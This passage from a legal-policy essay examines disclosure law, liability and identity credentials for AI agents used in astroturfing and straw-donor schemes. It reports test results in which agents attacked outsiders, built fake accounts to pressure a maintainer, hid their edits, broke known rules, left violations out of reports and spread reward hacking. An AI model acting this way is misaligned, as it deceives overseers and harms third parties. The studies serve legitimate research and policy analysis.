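This law is better suited to AI agents because it depends on who spent the money, not on who did the work. If the gas company's agents emailed 200,000 Washington residents asking them to write to their legislators, the company would have to register even if no employee spent much time on it. But if the agents did something far more dishonest, inventing 200,000 residents and writing to legislators in their names, the grassroots law probably would not apply, because the agents would not have urged the public to do anything. The state's ordinary lobbying rules might still apply.

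Penalties can be small. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission (2025) fined the Tobacco-Free Action Fund $5,000, half of it suspended, for registering a campaign 68 days late. The group had reported spending $289,585 in one month.

Disclosure also needs to come before officials decide, because it is of little use afterward. Washington State now gives sponsors 24 hours to register when the legislature is in session. Before 2023 they had 30 days, according to the Washington State Legislature's *HB 1317* (2023).

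New Mexico had to sue a group called Elevate New Mexico to find out who was funding it. In February and March 2026, the group ran advertisements urging state officials to approve air permits for gas plants that would power a data centre, Project Jupiter. Its mailers did not reveal who had paid for them, according to the lawsuit, as quoted in Searchlight New Mexico's *Group that urged New Mexicans to support Project Jupiter discloses finances*. After a settlement in July, the group disclosed $3,667,000 in contributions, all from Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the company that had applied for the permits, according to the New Mexico State Ethics Commission's *State Ethics Commission announces settlement agreement with Elevate New Mexico* (2026). People who saw the advertisements in March, during the public comment period, could not have known this when they decided whether to comment. The group's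 lawyer maintains that it had complied with the law all along, and he would not answer questions about the individuals behind it.

### Foreign sponsors and Tenet Media

Federal law is much stricter about foreign sponsors. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) covers people who act at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, in the words of the U.S. Code. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they must register if they engage in political activities, do public relations or political consulting, handle money for the principal, or represent it before the government while in the United States.

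In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly putting nearly $10 million into Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that paid well-known American commentators to make videos. One contract offered $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus, according to Hacking But Legal's *Paid, Hidden, and Legal*, a commentary on the case. Tenet posted about 2,000 videos, none of which disclosed a Russian connection. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *US authorities indict two RT employees for covertly funding Russian propaganda* reports that the videos had more than 16 million views on YouTube.

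The indictment alleges that Tenet's founders knew the money was Russian but told others it came from a fictitious European financier. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reported that neither the founders nor the company had registered under FARA. Prosecutors charged only the two RT employees, who were in Moscow. They did not accuse the commentators of wrongdoing and said some had been misled about the source of the money, according to ABC News' *Right-wing influencers were duped to work for covert Russian influence operation*.

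With AI agents, an RT employee could run a hundred invented American commentators from Moscow and might not need a company in Tennessee. There would then be no founders to register and no private messages between them for investigators to read. It is unclear how FARA would apply, because it covers people who act "within the United States" and software on an American server is not a person. Prosecutors could argue that the employee engaged in political activities within the country by posting to Americans, but even if a court agreed, they could not arrest the employee in Moscow.

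FARA would not have applied if an American billionaire living in Texas had paid Tenet the same $10 million through the same shell companies. Its definition of a foreign principal excludes American citizens who live in the United States and organisations formed and based there.

Hacking But Legal concludes that no other federal law would require disclosure either. That is mostly right, but anyone who spends more than $250 in a year on messages that expressly urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate must generally report the spending to the FEC. Tenet's videos, however, commented on subjects such as immigration and inflation. An American sponsor could pay for similar commentary without reporting it, as long as the videos did not expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate and the sponsor did not plan them with a campaign.

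### Disclaimers and paid influencers

FEC rules usually require online political advertisements to carry a disclaimer stating who paid for them and whether a candidate authorised them. The requirement covers content that somebody pays to place on another person's website, app or advertising platform. It applies to political committees, and to anyone else whose advertisement expressly supports or opposes a federal candidate or asks for contributions. When the FEC updated the rule in 2022, it kept exemptions for small items and for cases where a disclaimer would be impracticable.

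The rule does not cover influencers whom a campaign pays to post on their own accounts, and in December 2023 the FEC declined to extend it to them. According to Hacking But Legal, the majority thought that such a post resembled a celebrity's endorsement more than a paid advertisement. Commissioners Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard called the decision a missed "golden opportunity". The majority's comparison seems weak, because a paid influencer, unlike a celebrity who volunteers an endorsement, may be posting for the money. The campaign must still report what it spent, but few people who see a post will look through FEC filings, and those who do may find only the name of a marketing agency.

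A principal that spent $350,000 on advertisements for a candidate would have to put a disclaimer on each one. If it instead paid 700 influencers $500 each, their posts would not need disclaimers. Posts from accounts run by its AI agents would not need them either, because nobody would be paying to place those posts.

The principal might not have to report what it spent on the agents. In 2006 the FEC decided that individuals' unpaid political activity on the internet does not count as spending, and neither do the equipment and services they use for it. This exemption protects people who blog about politics at home. An individual who ran 1,000 agents at home could plausibly claim it too, although a company could not.

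In 2025 the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to require disclaimers on paid influencer posts, but the agency lacked the quorum to respond. Texas and California have already passed influencer laws.

### California's bot law

Senate Bill 1001, a California law that took effect in July 2019, prohibits using bots that pose as people to make a sale or influence an election. It applies when the bot communicates online with someone in California. Under the law, a bot is an automated account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". An operator who clearly discloses that the account is a bot does not break the law.

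If a principal's agents posed as California voters and made false claims about a ballot measure, the principal would probably be violating this law. The principal could comply by labelling every account as a bot, without naming itself. Readers might then see 100 bots opposing the measure without learning that they all belonged to one oil company. The law also doesn't cover attempts to influence a legislator's vote on a bill or an air board's vote.

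California appears never to have brought a public enforcement case under this law. One likely reason is that the law has no penalty of its own, so the state would have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. Investigators would also need to prove that an account was automated and that its operator meant to deceive, which they could rarely do from the posts alone.

### Real people and a central script

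A sponsor can avoid the bot law by having a real person approve each post, as in the cyborg propaganda described earlier. *Puppets or partners?*, the paper that coined the term, names several companies that sell such systems. LogiVote writes a different comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Greenfly offers to "synchronize an army of advocates". Some of the paper's evidence comes from marketing material, which is better evidence of what the companies offer than of how often campaigns use it.

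This is arguably deceptive because it misleads readers about how independent the posts are. Each post comes from a real person who has agreed to it, but someone who reads twenty of them may think that twenty people reached the same view separately. Campaigns have always given supporters slogans, but a crowd with identical signs is obviously organised. The software removes that clue by rewording the message for each user, and it may also imitate the user's usual style so that even friends don't notice.

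The case for calling it ordinary organising is that people who share a cause are entitled to act together. The paper compares this to a union because people whose individual posts would go unnoticed can pool their influence. Some may hold a firm opinion about a tax bill but lack the skill or confidence to write about it. If they read a draft written for them, agree with it and can change it, the message is theirs in much the same way as a form letter they choose to sign.

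The paper sets four conditions for accepting the second view. Poorly funded groups must have access to the tools on terms similar to those for rich groups. Users must be able to find out who directs and funds the campaign. They must also be able to make real changes to the text. Whoever runs the system must be identifiable and subject to the same disclosure rules as other political spenders. The paper concludes that commercial systems fail all four conditions.

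These conditions mix fairness with honesty. A rich sponsor that put its name on every post would have an unfair advantage, but it would not be deceiving anyone about the source. A campaign could also tell its volunteers everything and still mislead the people who read their posts. Deception depends mostly on whether readers can find out that the posts have a common sponsor.

American law seldom requires a sponsor to disclose that many advocates work for it. Unpaid users are not lobbyists, and posts on their own accounts need no FEC disclaimer. Washington State's grassroots lobbying law is more likely to require disclosure, because a sponsor that spent enough on asking users to post about a state bill would probably have to register. It is less clear whether 5,000 differently worded posts count as the kind of "mass communication" that must carry the sponsor's name.

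The paper proposes treating the companies that run these systems as political action committees, which would have to disclose their funding. That would suit election campaigns fairly well but would be awkward for a campaign about a tax bill or a furnace rule, because political committees are defined by their role in elections.

### The right to speak anonymously

Any duty to disclose has to respect a constitutional right to anonymous political speech. The leading case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre because some of the leaflets she distributed against a school tax did not carry her name and address, and the Supreme Court struck down the law. She had written the leaflets herself but signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", so the Court was protecting someone who had presented her own views as those of a group.

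The Court has also protected people who join a cause. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), it held that the state could not make the civil rights organisation hand over its membership list, because exposure could discourage people from joining. But in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), it upheld a federal lobbying disclosure law by interpreting it to cover only direct contact with Congress.

The Institute for Free Speech (2009), which opposes such disclosure, argues that grassroots disclosure laws are unconstitutional, relying on *Harriss* and a 1945 ruling about the registration of union organisers. But the Congressional Research Service found in 2008 that courts had increasingly upheld such state laws, and thought that a narrow federal law covering only paid campaigns above a certain size would probably survive a constitutional challenge. A group could still seek an exemption by showing that disclosure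 would probably expose its members to harassment.

That assessment is now somewhat dated. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their major donors' names, because it was not narrowly tailored to the state's needs. A federal grassroots law would have to meet the same test. *Citizens United* is more helpful to supporters of disclosure, because it upheld disclosure requirements for election advertising.

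A ban on invented people would face a different problem, since a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. Most of the justices agreed on this in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A state could probably punish someone who used a real voter's name without permission. It would have more trouble banning every invented persona that argues about politics, because novelists and pamphleteers have used them for centuries.

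Under these cases, a law requiring a sponsor to disclose a large paid campaign is much more likely to be upheld than one requiring every speaker to sign their name. Most laws distinguish large campaigns from individual speakers by how much the sponsor spends. That worked reasonably well when reaching 100,000 people meant paying for printing and postage. Now both someone in McIntyre's position and the gas company could have agents email that many people for less than Washington's $1,500 threshold.

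## Who is responsible if an AI agent devises the scheme itself?

In the cases so far, the principal wanted the false donors or commenters. Suppose instead that a principal gives 100 agents $350,000 and tells them only to get a candidate as much support as possible, and nobody suggests how. The agents find 100 people online, ask each of them to give $3,500 and repay them all. Or they invent the 100 donors, and also send an agency comments from 10,000 invented people in favour of a rule the candidate likes.

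No known case decides who would be liable. The answer depends mostly on what the principal knew or suspected, so it helps to know how often agents break rules without being asked to.

### The UK security test

The best-documented example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this count.

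In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering its accounts to other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents used them. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

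Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it invented several people to put pressure on one decision-maker, which is a small Sybil attack. The test did not concern donations or elections.

The test conditions were unusual. The testers had left internet access on, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. A principal who demands $350,000 for an unpopular candidate might accidentally create similar pressure. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

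In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation. They edited the agent's notes to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

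They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning usually described its surroundings as fabricated. Anthropic's newer models made the attempt in at most 1 per cent of runs, but they were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their alignment, so they might behave less well in real work.

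The most useful finding for a principal is that a model's actions can differ from its answers. An agent may correctly explain that repaying donors is illegal and then repay them. However, the evidence for this difference comes only from hacking exercises, and severe incidents seem rare. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found only four such incidents, all in exercises whose instructions wrongly said there was no internet access.

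### Rules the principal never mentions

Few principals will explain campaign finance law to their agents. An agent is more likely to come across it while working, perhaps in the small print of a donation page.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying a claim that was on hold for a fraud review. The agents broke the rule in 4.7 per cent of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2 per cent when it was in an internal document. When the software running the agents also prompted them to keep going until the task was finished, these rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent.

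Almost none of these violations came from ignorance of the rule. In 98.3 per cent of the cases where an agent under that pressure broke a rule stated in a document, the rule had appeared on its screen before it first used a work tool. In a smaller sample, 89 per cent of the agents that broke such a rule had written the rule down first. Their final reports often left out the violation, so a principal who relied on the reports could miss it.

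None of the tasks was political, but the results suggest that a principal who adds "never repay a donor or use anyone else's name" to the agents' instruction will probably get better conduct than one who relies on them to recognise that the law applies. The choice of model matters even more. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the document's rule in 1.0 per cent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 per cent.

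### One cheat among 100 agents

One agent's bad idea can also spread to a principal's other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents wrote computer code, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty, and only code that broke the rules could pass. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat listed as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

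Catching the cheats had limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better in one experiment, where a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, most agents cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

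Vaid studied only programming tasks, not donations or elections, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, a donation page accepts most gifts automatically. If one agent repaid a donor and the gift went through, and the other 99 agents could read about it in a shared log, their situation would resemble the one in these experiments.

A scheme's spread between agents is easier to stop when one principal runs them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts systems that a single organisation governs with open environments where nobody has authority over every agent. A principal with 100 agents can change their instructions, separate their logs or turn them off, and so could not plausibly blame the agents.

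### Tests of political tasks

No published test appears to have counted how many straw donors AI agents use when asked to raise money for a candidate. The closest experiment is about campaign statements.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models write statements from the biographies of real candidates. A larger model played 20 voters with different personalities, who chose between pairs of statements, and El and Zou trained the small models on the winning statements and the voters' comments. The trained Llama model beat its untrained version in 54.9 per cent of contests, and the share of its statements that contained disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. The trained Qwen model won 53.0 per cent of its contests, and its share with disinformation rose from 5.7 to 7.2 per cent. Disinformation increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

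These are small increases in a simulation, and another model judged what counted as disinformation. The training also rewarded votes directly, which an ordinary instruction does not do. The experiment shows that a model can become less honest when its trainers only want it to be more popular, but it is weak evidence about whether an agent would invent a donor.

### If nobody knew

A principal whose agents repaid donors may have broken Section 30122 without knowing it, because the clause on making a contribution does not mention knowledge. The FEC has an easier case under the contribution limit, because a donor who exceeds it, even unknowingly, breaks the law. A committee breaks the law only if it knowingly accepts too much.

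The fine depends heavily on whether the principal knew about the scheme. Under 52 U.S.C. § 30109, the maximum fine for an ordinary violation is the sum involved or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. For a knowing and wilful violation of Section 30122, a court can impose a fine of three to ten times the sum. If the scheme involved $350,000, a principal who didn't know about it would risk a fine of up to that amount, compared with $1.05 million to $3.5 million for a knowing and wilful violation.

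A criminal conviction requires a knowing and wilful violation, so the defendant must have known the facts, here that the agents were repaying donors. Wilfulness generally also requires knowing that this was unlawful, though not necessarily which law it broke. The Supreme Court read the word that way in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence. If no human knew what the agents were doing, neither the principal nor the software has committed the crime.

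The recruits may face more legal risk than the principal. They knew that someone else was paying for gifts in their names, even though no human had asked them to take part. If they also knew that this was illegal, the 100 recruits would be the only people in the scheme who had committed a crime.

If an agent's scheme involves money, the principal will probably find out, because repaying 100 people takes 100 payments, which will appear on the next bank statement. Invented commenters leave no such record, and there is no limit on comments that the principal could be penalized for exceeding. The federal ban on false statements and California's new law both require knowledge, so if agents invented 10,000 commenters and no human knew, probably nobody would have broken either law.

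### If the principal suspected

A principal who sees a serious risk and goes ahead anyway is reckless, which is generally not enough for a crime that requires knowledge. But courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness fairly narrowly. The person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

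Suppose the agents' first report contains the line "40 supporters recruited, incentives paid". A principal who reads it, guesses what it means and tells the agents to stop sending reports is probably wilfully blind, while one who skims the report and misses the line is careless. Prosecutors would also have to show that the principal knew such payments were illegal, which is easier with a political consultant than with a first-time donor.

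It would be much harder to convict someone who knew only that agents sometimes misbehave. A principal who had read about all these experiments would know that the risk was real, but not that a straw donor scheme was highly probable, because none of them measured how likely one is. This defence will weaken if such schemes become common, or if the principal's own agents have carried one out before.

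Some principals will hope that their agents cheat but take care never to say so. They still intend the cheating, and an instruction to win "as much support as possible" is a convenient way to hide that. An investigator would look at what happened after the instruction. If the agents asked whether they could offer people money and the principal replied "be creative, I don't need the details", the vague first instruction would no longer protect the principal much.

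### If the principal found out later

Criminal liability depends on what people knew when they acted, so learning about the repayments in December does not make an October gift a crime, but what the principal does next might be one. If the agents have promised repayments that are still due, a principal who learns of the promises and makes the payments has knowingly financed straw donations. Letting the agents continue the scheme would be just as bad. Deleting their logs to obstruct an investigation is a separate and potentially more serious felony.

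A principal who does nothing is in a better legal position than seems right. In civil disputes, someone who knowingly keeps the benefit of an act done on their behalf may have ratified it, and the law then treats the act as authorised from the start. The doctrine suits a contract, where the goods can be returned. Here the money has already gone to the candidate, and the principal keeps a senator's gratitude, which can't be returned. Ratification also requires an agent that the principal could have authorised in the legal sense, and software probably isn't one.

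No federal election rule clearly requires donors to report their own past violations, but the FEC's self-reporting policy offers substantially lower penalties to those who come forward, as Calspan did. Telling the campaign also matters, because only the campaign can refund the money and correct its reports.

### Instrument, employee or conspirator

Lawyers have several ways to make one person answer for what another did, and they fit software unequally well.

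The simplest answer is to treat the agent as a tool. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the source of the usual definition of a principal, regards a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly. The agents' gifts are then the principal's gifts, which is enough for a civil case over the contribution limit but does not show that the principal had a guilty mind.

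Criminal law has a similar rule in 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), under which someone who wilfully causes another to do what would be an offence can be punished as if they had done it themselves. Prosecutors use it against people who work through innocent intermediaries. It would probably cover a principal who counted on the agents to recruit straw donors, but not one who didn't expect them to.

Employers are liable for much of what their employees do at work, including acts the employer has forbidden. A company can even be guilty of an employee's crime if the employee acted within the job and partly for the company's benefit, as the Supreme Court accepted in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). An agent that recruits donors because its instructions call for support resembles an overzealous salesman, except that the law doesn't recognise it as having a state of mind that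 a court could attribute to the company. A court would have to invent one, and judges are reluctant to extend criminal liability by analogy. The rule would not help prosecute a rich individual either, because individuals are rarely guilty of their employees' crimes.

Conspiracy is the worst fit because it requires an agreement between at least two people. Courts have held that a person who agrees only with an undercover government agent has not conspired with anyone, because the government agent never meant to commit the crime. For the same reason, an agreement with software should not count as conspiracy. There is still no conspiracy if 100 AI agents share a plan. Prosecutors would need a second human, such as an assistant who approved the repayments along with the principal, or a recruit who understood that somebody behind the AI agent wanted the scheme.

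### What the committee must do

The campaign that receives the money breaks the ban only if it knows the money came through a straw donor, but its treasurer must still examine contributions for signs of illegality under 11 C.F.R. 103.3(b). If a gift raises a genuine question, the treasurer has 10 days to return or deposit it. A treasurer who deposits it must ask for evidence that it is legal and, if none appears, refund it within 30 days of receiving it. If a gift looked proper but the committee later discovers that it came through a straw donor, the committee must refund it within 30 days of the discovery.

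These duties do not depend on anyone's intentions, so they work equally well whether agents devised the scheme or a human ordered it. But they do depend on somebody noticing the scheme. The 30 days start if the principal confesses, but if the principal says nothing, the candidate may keep the money for good.

Campaigns will also use agents, which makes it less clear what a committee knows. Suppose a campaign's fundraising agent tells a donor who has reached the limit that his employees could give too and that he might reimburse them. The donor does so, and no human at the campaign has read the exchange. If a staff member had said the same thing, the law would generally attribute their knowledge to the committee. It is an open question whether the contents of an unread log also count as the committee's knowledge. It would be awkward, though, for a committee to argue that it knew nothing about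 its donors because it had handed fundraising to software.

### Shadow principals

All of this assumes that each agent has one principal, which the legal scholar Christina Lee disputes in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025). Agents act for their users, but the companies that design, build and market them also have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" on what they do. Lee calls these companies shadow principals. Lee argues that agency law cannot adequately deal with their part in a transaction and that their presence undermines its aims, but would adapt its existing tools rather than abandon them.

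The experiments suggest that two principals could give identical instructions and the same $350,000, and one could end up with straw donors only because of the model it chose. Developers therefore influence the outcome, and so do the people who write the software that runs the models. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, part of the pressure to finish came from the default instructions in that software, Hermes Agent. Whoever wrote those defaults made violations more likely without knowing anything about the tasks. A principal who never read them could fairly object that someone else told the agent not to stop until the task was done.

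The objection works better as an argument for leniency than as a defence. Section 30122 concerns who supplied the money and whose name is on the contribution. A developer who trained an agent to be persistent supplied neither the money nor the name, so the contributions are still the principal's. If everyone who influenced an agent counted as a co-donor, campaign reports would have to list software companies as donors, and readers would learn nothing more about who paid.

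The influence that the principal and the developer share over the agent matters more for blame and prevention. A principal can write a better instruction, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer can better see how often it breaks rules. Ordinary product liability would give developers little reason to act, because it compensates individuals for their injuries, while a disguised contribution harms the public at large.

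Lee's argument is strongest when the developer has political aims of its own. If a company quietly trained its agents to favour one party, and a million users told them to "support good candidates", the law would treat each user as a separate principal and the company as having contributed nothing, just as it would with the advocacy group that recommends a candidate to its followers' agents. But unlike the group's followers, who chose to take its advice, these users would not know that they were following the company's preference.

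### Agents built to obey the law

Another approach is to make the agent refuse, rather than look for a guilty human. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings, should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and that designers should make them refuse illegal orders as a conscientious employee would. Such an agent would not repay the 100 recruits, whatever its principal knew or hoped.

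This would close the gap left by mental-state requirements, since prevention doesn't depend on proving what anyone was thinking. But agents can know a rule and still break it. Most of the agents that broke document rules had read them, and Mythos 5 attacked people it correctly described as real when asked. Benchmarks based on actual law show similar problems. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put their task ahead of legal limits, and *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) found that agents did not reliably comply with EU law even when the requests were harmless.

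The best results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 kept to the rule in all of Vaid's experiments that included it, and GLM 5.3 almost always did in the office tasks, so developers can at least train models to obey rules. These results don't show whether that obedience would last through a year of unsupervised fundraising.

Some election rules are also too uncertain for an agent to apply mechanically. After *Whittemore*, it is unclear whether an agent that pays a contractor and mentions a candidate in the same message has financed a conduit contribution. A cautious agent would refuse to help with much lawful political activity. The developer would usually decide how cautious the agent should be, so making the agent follow the law would give more power to the developer, its shadow principal. A principal who wanted to cheat could also run an open model and train it to disregard the law.

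Even an imperfect refusal would help prosecutors prove their case, however. If an agent declines to repay donors and explains that doing so is a crime, the principal can no longer claim not to have known that. If the principal then rewords the instruction to get round the refusal, or moves the job to a model that will comply, that is good evidence that what followed was wilful.

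## What could tie AI agents to the person behind them?

An agent's log helps investigators only once they know whose agent it was. Several proposals would establish whose it is earlier by having people or their agents prove something about themselves before they comment or donate. Others would trace the money or make the principal answerable for whatever an agent does.

### One credential per person

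A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person only one. *Personhood credentials* (2024) suggests, for example, that a state could offer one to everyone with a tax number. The issuer checks each person once, perhaps against a passport. The holder can then prove to any website that they have a valid credential without giving their name.

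The website must also be able to detect when somebody uses the same credential twice, without identifying the holder. In one common design, the holder's phone stores a secret number and combines it with the website's name in a one-way calculation, code = H(secret, website). The website cannot recover the secret from the code. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code comes from a properly issued credential and reveals nothing else. If the same person returns to the same website, the phone produces the same code, and the website can refuse a second account. On a different website it produces an unrelated code, so the two websites cannot link their records.

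If the Medicaid website had required this in 2019, Weiss's program could have submitted only one comment instead of 1,001. The check would stop invented commenters. It would also stop most use of stolen names, because a leaked database contains names and addresses but not the secrets on people's phones. The issuer would be the trusted authority that Douceur thought a large network needed.

*Personhood credentials* recommends having several issuers, so that no single government or company controls who counts as a person. The drawback is that each person can hold several credentials. With three issuers, a principal could pass for three people on a website that accepts all three credentials, but would still need the credentials of 3,334 people to submit 10,000 comments.

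Credentials would do less for campaign finance. People who donate more than $200 have to give their names anyway, so a credential that hides the name wouldn't help, and recruited straw donors are real people who could each present a genuine credential. The check would catch only donations made under invented or stolen names.

### When people lend or sell their credentials

Recruited people are also a problem for public comments. *Personhood credentials* warns of "authentication farms", where people pass the personhood check and then hand their accounts to software. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that one-per-person guarantees hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their credentials.

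People have already sold verified identities from World, a company cofounded by Sam Altman that identifies people by scanning their irises. In 2023, according to The Block, the company found that somebody was paying people to sign up for a World ID that then went to another person's app. World put the problem at "a few hundred cases" and conceded that its precautions did not fully protect against collusion, ForkLog reported. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* describes a renewed accusation that the system has created a black market in verified accounts. Since World had attracted many of its users by offering them cryptocurrency for a scan, it is not surprising that some also accepted money from somebody else.

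Issuers can make it riskier to buy someone else's credential. A person who has sold a World ID can reclaim it with a second scan, and issuers can set credentials to expire quickly. Neither measure does much to prevent renting, where the holder keeps the phone and approves comments for a few dollars each.

Renting would still cost more than inventing people. If a rented approval cost $5, an illustrative price, the $4.2 million that the broadband industry spent on the net neutrality campaign would have bought 840,000 comments, about a tenth of what it got. A principal would also need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal the scheme. But $5,000 would buy comments from 1,000 real people, which might well be enough to sway a county board.

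Voting systems deter bribery through secrecy, because buyers don't want to pay for votes they can't check. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) applies this to gatherings where everyone who attends gets one digital token. For the hardest cases, it proposes that attendees use their real token in a private booth to delegate their later votes, so that anyone who has paid them can't watch. But comments and donations are public, so a buyer could check that the seller had made them as agreed.

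### Identifiers for agents

Websites could check agents instead of people. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes two credentials for each agent. An ownership credential identifies the human responsible for it, and a delegation credential, signed by that human, lists what the agent may do and for how long. The human can revoke the delegation early if the agent misbehaves. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) proposes locking the delegation with the user's biometric data, so that nobody can recover the agent's identity and permissions from it without a biometric match.

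World has a commercial version that leaves out the name. Its AgentKit, launched in March 2026 (Snow 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*), lets someone with a World ID delegate it to their agents. A website then learns that a unique person is behind an agent, but not who that person is (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). A World spokesperson quoted by MEXC said that one person can link several agents to the same ID and that websites can still enforce limits per person. An agency that received 100 comments from 100 such agents could see that they all came from one principal, but a campaign would also need the principal's name.

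Payment companies are building something closer to what campaigns need. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a particular transaction by signing a mandate tied to its contents. If a donation page required one, the campaign would have good evidence that the user had approved this gift to this candidate, and had not merely told an agent to "support good causes". *Provable Authority* also proposes a system for organisations that reserves part of an overall spending limit before it lets an agent act. If contributions worked this way, all of a principal's agents would draw on a single $3,500 allowance, which would prevent accidents such as two agents each giving the maximum because neither knew about the other.

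The technology is weakest when agents delegate tasks to other agents. Permissions should get narrower each time a task is passed on, but *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no deployed standard can verify a chain of several such steps, which it calls the central accountability gap. A swarm of 100 sub-agents is an example of this problem. Language-model agents can also agree to skip identity checks with each other, as they occasionally did in a test cited by *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). A website should run the check in ordinary software rather than leave it to a model's judgement.

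A more basic limitation of all these identifiers is that dishonest principals need not use them. An agent without one can fill in a web form as a person would, and the missing identifier won't distinguish it from human visitors, who don't have one either. Identifiers for agents alone would therefore mainly help honest principals prove their honesty. To catch dishonest principals' agents, websites would have to require credentials from humans too.

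### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

Congress is considering a much looser check for public comments. The Comment Integrity and Management Act, H.R. 9643, would require federal agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments and publish a policy for handling mass and computer-generated comments. The bill defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different signatories, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026).

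Rewording a comment probably wouldn't be enough to exclude it from this definition. If "substantively identical" means having the same substance, 10,000 paraphrases of one complaint about furnace prices would qualify. The bill also directs the White House budget office to advise agencies on using software to find such comments.

But AI agents can vary the substance as easily as the wording. One comment could be about furnace prices, another about the electricity grid and a third about a landlord who will pass on the cost. An agency could hardly call these comments substantively identical, because they share a purpose but make different arguments. It would also have to find out that someone had organised them. The definition also excludes comments that a principal files under its own name, because they do not come from different signatories.

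The label would therefore fall mostly on campaigns that hide nothing. If an environmental group gives 10,000 members the same form letter, every copy gets the label, while a hidden sponsor who sends 10,000 different machine-written letters may get none. The bill does call mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and leaves agencies' duty to consider them unchanged, but a reader who sees the label may still discount the letter.

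The bill separately defines computer-generated comments as those whose substance comes primarily from software. That definition would cover the 10,000 different letters, if anyone could identify them. The bill requires a policy for these comments but not a label, and it asks Congress's audit office to report within two years on how to recognise them.

Like a CAPTCHA, the bill's human check does not show whether comments come from different people. A person with a disability who has an agent submit their comment might also fail the check, since the bill has no equivalent of California's protection for people who use AI for their own participation. Much would depend on the budget office's guidance, which would be due 240 days after the bill became law.

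Congress considered an earlier version of this proposal in 2024, but it did not become law. The idea comes from recommendations by the Administrative Conference, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2024) explains, and a House committee approved the bill in March with support from both parties. The bill reached the Senate in May, and a Senate committee reported it with changes on 17 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended (U.S. Congress, 2024).

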